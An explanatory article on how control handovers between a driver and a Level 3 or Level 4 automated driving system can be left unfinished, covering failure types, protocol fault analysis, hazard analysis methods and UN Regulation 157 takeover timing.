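# When a vehicle handover is left unfinished: unresolved control between driver and automated driving system

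## What a handover is and how it can be left unfinished

A handover is the process of transferring responsibility for driving a car between a person and an automated driving system, the hardware and software that can do all of the driving within set conditions. For example, the driver may hand the driving to the system in a motorway jam and take it back when the jam clears. A handover is unfinished when one side has started it but the car has not reached a state where exactly one of them is driving. Both may be steering, or neither, or the driver may think the system is responsible while its software has the driver recorded as responsible.

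A handover transfers the driving task, which consists of steering, accelerating, braking and watching the road in real time. Standards call this the dynamic driving task. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the scale that most researchers use to describe how a car and its driver divide the task. At Level 0 the driver does all of it, and at Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 car manages both, but the driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the system asks. A Level 4 system provides its own fallback, so it never needs a person to take over while it operates within set conditions. A Level 5 system does the same without being limited to those conditions. Level 3 is awkward for handovers because it lets the driver stop watching but still relies on the driver to take over.

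### One trip on the motorway

Suppose a commuter is driving a Mercedes S-Class with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 option that Mercedes launched in Germany in 2022. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) describes its controls. When traffic slows the car to below 60 km/h, the system's German limit at launch, the driver presses one of two buttons on the steering wheel rim, at ten and two o'clock. A message in the instrument cluster confirms that the system is on, and lights on the wheel turn turquoise. Control authority (whose inputs the vehicle obeys) and responsibility for the driving task have now passed to the system, and the driver starts a film.

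Twenty minutes later the jam clears, and the system nears the limit of the conditions in which it is permitted to drive. It issues a transition demand, which research papers usually call a takeover request. Messages appear on both screens, the lights on the wheel turn red, a chime sounds and the seat belt tightens. The driver now has ten seconds to take over, the minimum under UN Regulation 157, the international rule for this kind of system. The system keeps driving throughout the transition phase, which lasts from the demand until the driver takes over or the fallback begins.

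In response to a demand to take over, the driver looks up, grips the wheel and steers. The system registers a deliberate input and switches off. In the basic sequence described in *When terminology hinders research* (Maggi, Romano and colleagues, 2022), the driver must still deal with whatever prompted the demand, and the handover ends only when the car is following a stable path under manual control. If the driver ignores the demand, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as switching on its hazard lights, stopping in its lane and contacting the emergency services.

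Control authority and responsibility moved together on this trip, but a driver can have one without the other. This is always the case at Level 2, where the car steers but the driver is responsible for what it does.

### Who asks, and who drives afterwards

The trip contained two handovers, which differed in more than direction. Lu and de Winter (2015), in *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving*, sort transitions into four types by who initiates them and who is in control afterwards.

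| Type | Who initiates | Who controls afterwards | Example in the motorway car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver-initiated automation control (DIAC) | Driver | System | The driver presses the button in the jam |
| Automation-initiated driver control (AIDC) | System | Driver | The jam clears and the system issues a transition demand |
| Driver-initiated driver control (DIDC) | Driver | Driver | The driver notices that the system has missed an obstacle and takes the wheel unasked |
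| Automation-initiated automation control (AIAC) | System | System | The driver has a heart attack while driving by hand, and a system capable of it takes over |

Lu and de Winter call the last two types active, because whoever starts the transition also ends up in control and has usually prepared for it. The first two are passive, because one party starts the transition and the other has to take control. Both ordinary handovers in a Level 3 trip are therefore passive. The riskier type is the one in which the system demands that the driver take over, because the driver may know nothing about the road, while a driver who presses the button to hand over control was driving a moment earlier and probably knows what it looks like. Lu and de Winter suggest that this is why most simulator experiments study that type.

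They are also wary of the heart-attack type because they recommend that automation not act without human consent, unless the person would be hurt if it did nothing. They also do not count a brief interruption as a transition if it leaves the allocation of control unchanged, such as when a driver adjusts the set speed of a cruise control.

A year later, Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, also classified transitions by whether they are required. This splits each driver-initiated type into an optional and a mandatory one, bringing the total to six types. The distinction is useful to designers because a driver who takes the wheel by choice can change their mind, unlike one who takes it because the system has failed.

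### Two processes that have to meet

Researchers use the terms "takeover" and "handover" inconsistently. Maggi and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and traced the inconsistencies to 73 of them. Some authors used "takeover" for the driver's part, some for the whole transition, and some as a synonym for "handover". The published standards were also inconsistent. Maggi and colleagues propose using the words for two parallel processes that occur in every transition. In a takeover, one agent takes back control of part or all of the driving task. In a handover, the other agent relinquishes it. They also define an initiator, who requests the transition, and a receiver, who receives the request.

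Many people still use "handover" for the whole exchange, which is convenient when the question is whether the exchange finished. But the two processes within it start at different times. The takeover has already begun when the commuter's eyes return to the road. In most of the studies that Maggi and colleagues reviewed, the system begins to release control only when steering or braking exceeds some threshold. They warn that this lag may make the transition worse, especially in a demanding situation.

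A handover can go wrong if the system gives up control before the driver has taken it, which leaves nobody driving, or if the driver takes control and the system does not give it up, which leaves both driving. A request for a handover does not guarantee that either step will begin, because the driver or system receiving it need not comply. A driver may ignore the request, and a system that monitors its driver might keep control if the driver is unfit to take it.

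### Three ways to fail

Johansson, Nilsson and Larsson (2017) name three risks in *Safe Transitions Between a Driver and an Automated Driving System*, a Swedish safety analysis of a Level 4 car: unfair transition, mode confusion and stuck in transition. All three can also happen to the Level 3 car in the traffic jam.

In an unfair transition, responsibility passes to a party that has not accepted it or cannot carry it. Suppose the commuter has fallen asleep over the film. The jam clears, the chime sounds, and ten seconds later the system switches itself off and records the driver as in charge, so the handover is formally complete. (Drive Pilot stops the car instead, but a poorly designed protocol could allow this.) A transition to the system can also be unfair. If the driver presses the button where spray hides the lane markings and the software accepts, the system becomes responsible for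 a task it cannot perform.

Mode confusion is a mismatch between the driver's belief about who is driving and the system's actual state. Suppose the commuter presses the button at 70 km/h, too fast for the system to engage, doesn't notice that the turquoise lights are off, and starts the film. The car's ordinary lane keeping and distance control are both on, so it keeps following the traffic much as if the system had engaged. The commuter is still responsible for driving but is watching the film. The 2024 BMW 7 Series created a clear opportunity for this confusion. According to Hua and colleagues, it was the first car with type approval for a Level 2 and a Level 3 system together, so the same car had two modes with opposite rules about where the driver may look.

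A handover is stuck in transition when it has begun but cannot finish, so that either neither party has control or it remains unresolved who has authority. For example, the commuter's car might switch to manual only when the driver turns the wheel and a sensor in the rim detects hands. If the driver is wearing thick gloves, the sensor might not detect their hands when they turn the wheel. If the designers wrote no rule for that case, the demand to take over keeps sounding and the driver keeps steering, while the system neither disengages nor resumes driving.

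These failures are easy to confuse because one can cause another. A driver who mistakes a stuck handover for a finished one is also in mode confusion. But the failures need different remedies. Better information may end mode confusion, because the driver's belief is wrong. It does little for a stuck handover, because the driver in gloves may understand perfectly well what is happening and still have no way to end it.

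### Stuck in the strict sense and in the wider one

"Neither party has control" and "authority stays unresolved" describe different situations on the road, and the 2016 framework of Lu and colleagues helps to separate them. It describes what the driver and system are doing at a given moment, while SAE levels set out what they should be doing. If the driver of a Level 3 car nods off, the car is still Level 3, but the driver's monitoring, which the framework represents as a quantity called alpha that runs from 0 to 1, drops to 0.

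The framework represents control as two pairs of switches, one pair for speed and one for steering. Each pair has a switch for the driver and a switch for the automation, so it has four possible settings: driver only, automation only, both, or neither. Together, the two pairs have sixteen combinations. In four of them, exactly one switch is on in each pair. These four are manual driving, the two kinds of partial assistance, and full control by the automation. In five more, speed and steering both have a controller and at least one of them has two. The remaining seven leave speed, steering, or both with no controller.

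Those seven are stuck in the strict sense. Lu and colleagues do not count them as driving states, because neither agent is performing the task, and they note that the automation may then attempt a pre-programmed action to reach a condition of minimal risk. The commuter could get there by gripping the wheel, which makes the system release the steering, and then letting go again to put the laptop away, thinking the red lights mean the system is still on. The software will not declare manual mode until the driver touches the pedals, and it will not steer again unless the driver presses the button. Meanwhile, at 60 km/h, the car travels nearly 17 metres every second.

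In the wider sense, authority is unresolved while one or both parties still act. For example, the driver in gloves is steering a car whose software has not accepted the change. At the exit, the driver turns the wheel towards the slip road, but the system does not count the input as a takeover, and its steering motor pulls back towards the middle of the lane. Having two controllers on one wheel is not in itself a failure, because shared control is designed to work this way, with an adjustable weight on each party's input. The exit case is unresolved because nothing sets the weights or determines when the sharing ends.

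The strict case is more urgent because a car that nobody steers will leave its lane. The wider case may be harder to notice. The car looks normal from inside and outside as long as the driver's intended path happens to match the system's planned path, and the conflict appears only when the two differ.

Lu and colleagues say that their diagram shows the current state but leaves out the sequence of a transition and attempts that go wrong. Every traded handover, in which control passes all at once, goes through a moment when authority is unsettled. A stuck handover and one half a second from completion would look the same in the diagram. A handover is stuck if nothing is bound to end the wait. An unanswered takeover demand in Drive Pilot does not leave the handover stuck, because the system still has control and begins to stop the car after ten seconds.

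### Which Level 3 cars are on sale in late 2026

Very few cars on sale have a Level 3 system, and private buyers in Europe or the United States may not be able to order one new. In August 2025, Hua and colleagues counted three makers with a Level 3 system on the market: Honda in Japan, Mercedes in Germany, California and Nevada, and BMW in Germany. Both German makers have since pulled back.

Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the new S-Class in January 2026 and removed it from the revised EQS, the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). The option had cost €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany. It worked only in congestion, on mapped motorways, in daylight and good weather, and at up to 64 km/h (40 mph, the American limit). The company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, now plans to skip Level 3 and begin series production of Level 4 after 2030. BMW's system had similar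 limits, working at up to 60 km/h on mapped divided motorways. Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW does not offer it on the facelifted 7 Series and blames weak demand, though development continues. Stellantis announced a system in February 2025 but shelved it before it reached any customer, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

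Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot, which appeared on the Legend in 2021, engages in heavy congestion, often below 30 km/h. It may ask the driver to take over when the car goes above about 50 km/h.

Mercedes instead sells a Level 2 system. In *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, Bierenkoven describes riding through San Francisco with a version that follows a route from address to address while the driver keeps watching the road. The driver is responsible throughout, so there is no Level 3 handover of responsibility. Mode confusion is still possible, and arguably becomes more likely as the car handles more of the trip.

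China is moving the other way, though so far with pilots and tests. Its industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 models in December 2025. One of them, the Arcfox AlphaS, runs as a pilot fleet on designated routes such as the Beijing Daxing Airport Expressway and had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October, according to Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). Volkswagen has begun road tests in Hefei and wants its technology ready by 2027, according to Xinhua's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026). A mandatory national safety standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027, and TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) lists human-machine interaction among the subjects the standard covers. In the United States, General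 Motors plans to introduce its eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026).

The next automated cars will probably drive faster. UN Regulation 157 already permits 130 km/h, and TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports that BYD has a permit to test at up to 120 km/h. During a ten-second transition phase, a car travels about 170 metres at 60 km/h and about 330 metres at 120 km/h.

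## Writing the handover protocol and finding where it can get stuck

A handover protocol sets out the messages that the driver and the system exchange during the transition phase, their order, and what each side does if the next one fails to arrive. A full protocol has four messages. The offer proposes that the other party drive, the acceptance agrees to it, and the confirmation shows that the acceptance arrived. The release comes when the party that has been driving stops steering and braking. Some messages are movements. For example, the driver can accept by turning the wheel, and feels the release when the steering motor stops resisting.

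*ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), the final report of a Swedish research project on the safety of automated vehicles, gives the example of a truck whose driver drives it out of the terminal manually and, once on the motorway, asks the system to take over. The system determines whether it can and informs the driver, who only then lets go. When the system detects that the conditions it can handle are about to end, it starts a negotiation to hand back control. If the negotiation fails, it brakes to a standstill in its lane. The driver can also ask for control at any time, again through a negotiation meant to prevent misunderstandings between driver and system.

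In a minimal protocol, the driver turns the wheel and the system gives up control. This is right for a driver who has just seen an obstacle the system missed and has no time to wait for a light to change. But a knee against the wheel can produce the same signal as a deliberate turn. In a multistep protocol, a stray movement has no effect unless a deliberate one follows it, but the extra steps take time, and the handover can stop at any of them. A car can use the multistep protocol for planned handovers, such as at the end of a traffic jam, and the minimal one for emergencies.

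### What a safe handover requires

Ruling out unfair transitions, mode confusion and stuck handovers takes four conditions:

- The party receiving the driving task is able to drive in the present situation.
- That party has accepted the task.
- The driver's belief about who is driving matches the system's record.
- Every wait ends within a set time, and it ends with somebody driving.

A handover that breaks either of the first two conditions is unfair. Breaking the third produces mode confusion, and breaking the fourth leaves the handover stuck. Warg counts a handover as stuck only once the delay impairs driving, so the designer has to set a maximum delay for each message.

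Ability is the hardest condition to check, because a button press does not show that the driver can control the car. *Safe Transitions From Automated to Manual Driving Using Driver Controllability Estimation*, by Nilsson, Falcone and Vinter, estimates a driver controllability set, which contains the vehicle states that a particular driver can control. The method then uses a vehicle model to calculate the states the car could reach during the transition, and classifies the handover as safe if all of them lie inside the set. A car in the middle of a sharp bend might fail this test and pass it a few seconds later on a straight road. Nilsson and colleagues estimated the sets of four drivers from motorway and city driving and tried the method in real vehicles. It worked as a classifier, but four drivers are very few, and a set estimated from past driving does not show whether the driver is awake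 now.

*Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) addresses both the driver's ability and the problem of waiting by adding an emergency mode to the manual and autonomous ones. As the system nears its design limits, it compares how well the car would be driven in each mode. If autonomous driving still scores higher, handing over would make the driving worse, so the car enters emergency mode and issues an alert. Otherwise, the system asks the driver to take over and keeps assessing their performance, entering emergency mode if they drive poorly. The system can therefore intervene even after the driver has accepted control, unlike a protocol that ends when the driver presses a button. However, the comparison depends on an accurate estimate of the driver's ability. If the estimate is too low, the car would enter emergency mode even though a competent driver was ready to take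 over.

### One fault at a time

A designer can find many of the weak points on paper by writing down, after each message, who is driving according to the software and who is driving according to the driver. The table does this for a system handing the driving back to the commuter. It uses the following protocol:

1. **Offer.** The system sounds a chime.
2. **Acceptance.** The driver grips the wheel and presses a button.
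3. **Confirmation.** A light on the wheel turns white, and the driver knows to start steering when it does.
4. **Release.** One second later the system lets go of the steering, and its software records the driver as in charge.

Each cell gives the software's record first and the driver's belief second. Each row after the first contains one lost message or one driver error. The protocol has no time limits yet.

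| What goes wrong | After the offer | After the acceptance | After the confirmation | After the release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | system / system | system / system | system / driver | driver / driver |
| Offer lost: the chime fails | system / system: **stuck** | never sent | never sent | never sent |
| Acceptance lost: the button does not register | system / system | system / system: **stuck** | never sent | never sent |
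| Confirmation lost: the light fails | system / system | system / system | system / system | driver / system: **confused**, nobody steers |
| Release lost: the steering motor keeps working | system / system | system / system | system / driver | driver / driver: **stuck**, both steer |
| Driver presses the button only to silence the chime | system / system | system / system | system / system | driver / system: **unfair** and **confused** |
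| Driver accepts while too drowsy to drive | system / system | system / system | system / driver | driver / driver: **unfair** |
| Driver takes the button press for the end of the handover | system / system | system / driver: **confused** | system / driver | driver / driver |

Even in a faultless handover, the driver and the system both steer for one second after the light turns white. This is fairly harmless as long as both are steering to stay in the lane. If the designer had put the release before the confirmation, neither would be steering during that second.

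The failed light is the most dangerous of the equipment faults. The software has registered the driver's acceptance, sent its confirmation and stopped driving, but the driver, who has done everything correctly, is still waiting for the signal. A failed chime leaves the system driving, which is safer as long as the system can handle the road.

In two of the bad endings, the driver's belief about who is driving matches the software's record. In the first, the steering motor fails to release. The driver believes they are driving and the software has recorded this, but the motor is still pulling at the wheel. The protocol therefore has to check what the motor is doing as well as what the software has recorded. In the second, the driver is drowsy, and the handover is unfair even though the driver's belief matches the record.

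The driver errors in the table are foreseeable. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) gives false recognition and misjudgement as causes of foreseeable misuse. A driver who mistakes the button press for the end of the handover has falsely recognised the car's state, and one who accepts while drowsy has misjudged their own condition.

Adding a time limit changes what happens in the cells where the protocol gets stuck, though not always for the better. If time runs out after a failed chime, a protocol that starts a minimum risk manoeuvre brings the car to a controlled stop, while one that simply releases the steering makes the transition unfair. The two protocols behave the same when the driver answers promptly.

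Faults can also combine. A driver who thinks the button press completes the handover causes little harm if the rest of the sequence follows within a second or two. But if the button press also fails to register, the driver goes on steering against a system that is still waiting for a response. This combination of one equipment fault and one driver error leads to the unresolved motorway exit again. A complete analysis would also have to cover pairs of faults. The seven single faults in the table make 21 pairs, though some cannot occur together.

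The table also treats belief as all or nothing, when a driver may be more or less sure. *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* formalises the beliefs a person may have about the current mode. In a hidden Markov model, the state itself is out of sight and an observer infers it from signs. Take the commuter who pressed the button at 70 km/h, too fast for the Level 3 system to engage. Suppose the commuter is 95% sure that it did engage, and then watches the car follow its lane for a while. A car under the Level 3 system would do so 99% of the time, say, and one with ordinary lane keeping 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the commuter's confidence becomes

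0.95 × 0.99 / (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.952.

A minute of watching the car has taught the commuter almost nothing, because both modes produce nearly the same behaviour.

### Why another confirmation does not settle it

To guard against a failed light, the protocol can require the driver to squeeze a paddle when the light turns white. The system keeps steering until it registers the squeeze, so it also keeps steering if the light fails. But the squeeze can fail to register, and then the driver believes the handover is over while the system is still steering. A tone could confirm that the squeeze registered, but the tone can fail too. If the driver waits for it before steering, nobody is steering, because the system has already stopped, just as when the light failed.

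Computer scientists call this the Two Generals' Problem, after two armies that must attack together but can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. No number of messages solves it. Suppose some protocol guaranteed that driver and system always agreed, whichever messages were lost. The sender of the last message gets no reply, and so must act the same way whether or not it arrives. The receiver must also act the same way in both cases, or the two could disagree. The protocol would therefore work without the last message. Repeating the argument removes every message, and driver and system would have to change over without communicating at all.

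Confirmations are still useful because each one can make a mismatch rarer or shorter. The designer can choose which kind of mismatch remains. If the last message goes from the party taking over to the party letting go, losing it leaves both of them driving. If it goes the other way and the receiver waits for it, losing it leaves nobody driving. Two drivers for a few seconds is usually the better failure, so the party letting go should wait for the last message, with a time limit to keep the overlap from lasting.

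### A control with a sensor and a lock

Using fewer messages can also reduce the doubt. If the position of a lever determines who is driving, the driver and the system can both check it at any moment, and neither has to keep track of the signals it has received. In a paper from the ESPLANADE project, Johansson and colleagues analysed an example control with a sensor and a lock to find out which parts of the driver-car interface need safety requirements if the car is to avoid all three transition hazards.

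Picture the control as a lever with a manual and an automatic position. The sensor reads the position, and the system works the lock. To offer to drive, the system unlocks the lever. The driver accepts by moving it, the sensor registers the new position, and the lock closes again. On the way back, the system unlocks the lever and goes on driving until the driver moves it. The hazards now attach to particular parts:

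- If the lock fails open, the driver can switch to automatic when spray hides the lane markings, or catch the lever with a sleeve and end up in charge in the middle of a film. Both transitions are unfair.
- If the sensor reads "manual" while the lever is at "automatic", the software stops driving and the driver has every reason to think it hasn't. This is mode confusion.
- If the lock jams shut, the driver cannot take over and the handover is stuck. The system is still driving, so a Level 4 car can carry on or stop by itself.

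A broken display has none of these effects. The lever stays where it is, the sensor keeps reading it, and the same party keeps driving. Johansson and colleagues found that safety requirements on the sensor and the lock were enough, and that the visual feedback to the driver needed none.

The result depends on how many mistakes the analyst assumes a driver may make. Johansson and colleagues allow for single, double or multiple driver failures, and their method identifies the requirements on the interface under each assumption. With the lever, a single failure might be pulling it at the wrong moment, which a closed lock makes harmless. A double failure might be forgetting to move the lever and then failing to look at it before letting go of the wheel. Warg asks that the procedure tolerate "any reasonable human mistake", which leaves open whether two mistakes in a row are reasonable, though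 they may well be for a tired driver at the end of a long trip.

Some made-up numbers show why a better display can add so little. Suppose the driver overlooks a light in one handover out of 100 and the lamp fails in one out of a million. The driver then misses the signal with a probability of about 0.010001. A perfect lamp would only reduce this to 0.01, because the driver would still overlook it just as often. Now suppose that a wrong transition requires both a driver error, again one in 100, and a failure of the lock, one in a million. If the two are independent, the probability is 0.01 × 0.000001, or one in 100 million. Making the lock ten times more reliable would make a wrong transition ten times less likely.

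The finding comes from analysing one design, without drivers, for a Level 4 car that never depends on the driver to respond. It does not show that displays are unimportant for safety. The project also divided the safety of such a car into three problems: safe driving by the system, safe driving by the person, and safe transitions between them. Warg classes a driver who mistakenly relies on an inactive system as a problem of safe driving by the person. The commuter who started a film at 70 km/h is an example. Neither a sensor nor a lock would have helped, because the car was correctly in manual mode throughout. Drivers do misread displays on the road, which is a good reason both to improve displays and to avoid making the safety of a transition depend on them.

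The lock would also be hard to use in a Level 3 car. Drive Pilot lets the driver take over by steering, and a lock that prevented this would stop the driver from avoiding an obstacle the system has missed. The result about the sensor does carry over, so whatever a Level 3 car uses to detect that the driver has taken over needs the same scrutiny as the lever's sensor. This includes a sensor in the rim, which must detect hands in thick gloves.

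### How hazard analysis looks for stuck states

"Safety requirement" here has the technical meaning used in ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Analysts rate each hazardous event for severity (S0 to S3), exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm (E0 to E4), and controllability, meaning how well the people involved can still avoid harm (C0 to C3, where C3 is the worst). The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). A higher level requires more rigorous development and testing of the part. An event that needs no ASIL is labelled QM, for ordinary quality management. When none of the ratings is zero, the level can be found by adding the three numbers: 7 gives A,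 8 gives B, 9 gives C, 10 gives D, and anything lower gives QM.

Suppose the steering assistance drops out on a motorway, with a severity of 3 and an exposure of 4. An attentive driver with both hands on the wheel can correct this easily, so controllability is 1, the sum is 8 and the level is B. If the driver is watching a film when the same fault occurs, controllability is 3, the sum is 10 and the level is D.

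*An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* (Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid, 2020) traces this dependence on the driver to the history of the method. The controllability rating goes back to British guidelines from the 1990s, when electronics were replacing mechanical engine controls and a driver was always part of the control loop. The usual remedy for a fault was to disable the faulty function until somebody repaired it. In a car that is driving itself, disabling the function hands control to the driver, possibly unfairly.

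An analyst can still find stuck handovers with the standard's approach if mode changes are included among the functions that may fail. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) includes them for a driverless truck that shields roadworks from traffic. For each operating mode, the analysis considers a change that happens when it should not and a permitted change that fails to happen. If the truck fails to leave its "safe halt" mode, there is no hazard because it is standing still. If it wrongly switches from safe halt to the mode for following a leading vehicle, its supervision detects that the conditions are not met and returns it to safe halt.

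The same two failures account for much of what can go wrong in the commuter's car. An unintended change to manual is an unfair transition, and a change to manual that fails to happen is a stuck handover. Both can cause harm because the car, unlike the truck, is moving at 60 km/h. But the rows describe only what the vehicle does, not what the driver believes. A failed change to automatic may be only a minor inconvenience if the driver notices it, but it is more serious if the driver thinks the change succeeded.

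Warg's more basic objection is that this form of analysis is not suited to direct use on an automated driving system. There are too many traffic situations to list, and the system can lower its own risk by driving more cautiously, which changes the exposure that the analyst was trying to rate. The project proposes a quantitative risk norm instead. It sets a maximum acceptable frequency for each class of consequence, from minor annoyance to death, and derives one safety goal from each type of incident. The incident types are defined so that every possible incident belongs to one of them. Under such a norm, collisions that follow a stuck handover would count toward the same limits as all other collisions. The designer could use the limits to work out how rare these collisions must be, but not where in the protocol they originate.

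Some stuck handovers involve no malfunction at all. The sensor that misses a gloved hand may be working exactly to specification. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for such cases by treating an accident as a failure of control. The analyst draws the controllers, what they control and the feedback between them, and then examines each control action. Could it cause harm if it is missing, if it is given in the wrong circumstances, if it comes too early or too late, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long? For the release of the steering, these questions produce four different hazards:

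- The system does not release, although the driver has accepted, so both steer.
- It releases although the driver has not accepted, which is unfair.
- It releases before the driver's hands reach the wheel, so nobody steers.
- It begins to release and stops halfway, leaving the driver to steer against part of the motor's force.

The analyst then asks how each unsafe control action could happen, including through missing or misunderstood feedback. *Missing no Interaction* uses STPA to find hazardous interactions in automated driving that arise when nothing has malfunctioned. The alternative it describes is largely brainstorming over the specification.

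STPA diagrams usually put the human at the top, supervising a machine that does the work. Monkhouse and Ward (2024), in *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control*, argue that this suits an industrial control room better than a car. A driver using lane keeping assistance supervises the system while turning the same steering wheel, so the two share low-level control as well as high-level decisions. Their method combines a model of vehicle control with steps inspired by STPA.

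The model by Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid divides driving into three levels, following the psychologist John Michon. At the strategic level the driver chooses a route, at the manoeuvring level they negotiate a junction or pick a speed, and at the control level they steer and brake. The original plan was to split the "driver" box of the older model between human and machine. This made the diagram too complicated, but it showed how differently the two perceive the same road, which matters most when control passes from one to the other. At the motorway exit, the driver's strategic goal is to leave the motorway, and the system's manoeuvre is to stay in lane. Both steer competently, but an analyst who examines the steering commands one by one will see that they conflict. The three levels show that this happens because the system has no information about where the driver wants to go. The researchers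 tried the model on three driver assistance systems and concluded that it could help to find causes of this kind but needed an accompanying method, which the 2024 paper offers.

These analyses can all miss timing problems if every step is acceptable on its own. In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), the analyst describes each human or machine function by its input, output, preconditions, resources, timing and control, then traces how normal variation in one function affects the others. Suppose the driver normally needs four seconds to put away a laptop and two to take in the road, the grip sensor needs one second, and the system's own check needs another. The total of eight seconds fits into a ten-second transition phase. If each step takes one second longer, the total is twelve, and the fallback begins just as the driver is about to take over, even though no part has failed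 and no command was wrong. The steps also influence each other, since a driver who starts late may hurry and press the button without looking at the road.

*Towards Safety Analysis of Interactions Between Human Users and Automated Driving Systems* (Warg, Ursing and colleagues, 2020) proposes the most direct method for the protocol itself. The designer draws a proposed protocol as a sequence of messages between driver and system, with the possible combinations of time intervals. The analysis starts at each point where the two could differ about how far the transition has got. From there, a cause-consequence diagram shows what happens if the next step succeeds and if it fails. For each failed step, a fault tree traces the possible causes, which may be a broken component, a human error or both. If the remaining risk is too high, the designer changes the interface and starts again.

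This method does systematically what the belief table does by hand, and it includes both a dead lamp and a driver who looked away in the same fault tree. It has had little use so far. VALU3S's catalogue entry on the method, *Human interaction safety analysis (HISA)*, lists a lack of dedicated tools and of application to real use cases among the limitations. The fault trees also need a model of human behaviour, including how often drivers miss a chime or press a button without thinking, and analysts cannot get those figures from the protocol.

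## Asking the driver to take over and escalating the warning

A Level 3 handover back to the driver begins when the system issues a transition demand, which is the offer in the handover protocol. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) specifies when the system must issue the demand, how the warning must intensify, and the minimum time the driver has to respond. The regulation applies to automated lane keeping systems on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

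### What triggers a demand

The timing of the demand depends on its cause. A planned event is one that the system knows about in advance, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route. The system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver never responds. An unplanned event is one that designers can expect but the system cannot foresee on a particular trip, such as roadworks, missing lane markings, bad weather or a load falling from a truck. The system must issue the demand as soon as it detects such an event or a failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation.

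The rule for planned events implies a minimum distance between the demand and the exit. At the maximum of 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the most the system should normally use for the stop, takes another 163 metres. If the car holds its speed until it brakes, the system has to issue the demand at least 524 metres before the exit. With gentler braking at 2 m/s², the distance is 687 metres.

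Unplanned events have no such margin. If the system detects roadworks 300 metres ahead at 130 km/h, the car would reach them in 8.3 seconds, before the driver's ten seconds are up, so the system itself has to slow the car. The regulation allows this during the transition phase, and also allows the car to stop if something is blocking its path.

Some triggers have nothing to do with the road ahead. The system must issue a demand if the recorder that logs its interactions with the driver stops working, or if the driver switches on an indicator or presses a pedal firmly enough. The driver therefore can't tell from the chime alone whether there is danger ahead. The commuter looking up from the film may wrongly expect an obstacle on an empty motorway, or a routine exit when a truck's load is in the lane.

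### The first ten seconds

The table gives the timing of an ordinary demand, along with the distance the car covers if it holds its speed.

| Time since the demand | What happens | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | The system gives a visual warning with a sound, a vibration or both, and the car's own screens stop showing films and games | 0 m | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | The warning intensifies and now includes something the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still | 67 m | 144 m |
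| 10 s at the earliest | The minimum risk manoeuvre begins if the driver has not taken over | 167 m | 361 m |

While it keeps driving, the system also operates the wipers, demister and lights when the driver will need them, so that the driver doesn't look up at a fogged windscreen. If it can change lanes, it should avoid starting a lane change when a takeover demand is known to be due partway through.

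Blanking the screens removes one distraction and gives the driver another sign that something has changed, but the car can blank only its own screens. If the commuter is watching the film on a laptop, the film will keep playing, and the commuter will still have to put the laptop down to free both hands.

The driver cannot mute the takeover demand and go back to watching a film. The demand ends only when the driver switches the system off using inputs defined by the regulation, or when the minimum risk manoeuvre begins.

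The regulation sets no deadline for starting the manoeuvre, except that the car must stop before a planned event. A manufacturer could wait 15 seconds on a clear road, which would give slow drivers more time and do little harm while the system can still drive. But a designer who wants a time limit on every wait has to choose it themselves.

The system can also make the ten seconds safer by slowing the car. If it brakes gently at 1 m/s² from the moment of the demand, a car travelling at 130 km/h covers 311 metres in that time instead of 361 and slows to 94 km/h. A driver who takes over late then has a slower car to control. The drawback is that following traffic has to slow down too, even when the driver would have responded in three seconds.

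After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin immediately. The failure may be in the car, such as a loss of power, a brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, or in an essential part of the system, such as an electronic control unit. The loss of a single sensor does not count as severe unless something else also affects safe operation. Manufacturers must declare in advance which failures they will treat this way. The driver may then not get the ten seconds, but the system must still try to make a safe transfer possible.

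### Checking that somebody can respond

The system must monitor the driver before a handover is needed. It must issue a demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unfastens the seat belt. It must also check that the driver is available, meaning in a suitable position and able to respond.

The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate criteria have each shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. The regulation's examples include blinking, eye closure, a conscious movement of the head or body, and the use of a control reserved for the driver. The system immediately gives a distinctive warning if the driver is deemed unavailable or if it can no longer monitor two criteria, for example because sunglasses hide the driver's eyes from the camera. The warning stops when the driver responds appropriately. If it lasts 15 seconds,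 the system must issue a transition demand.

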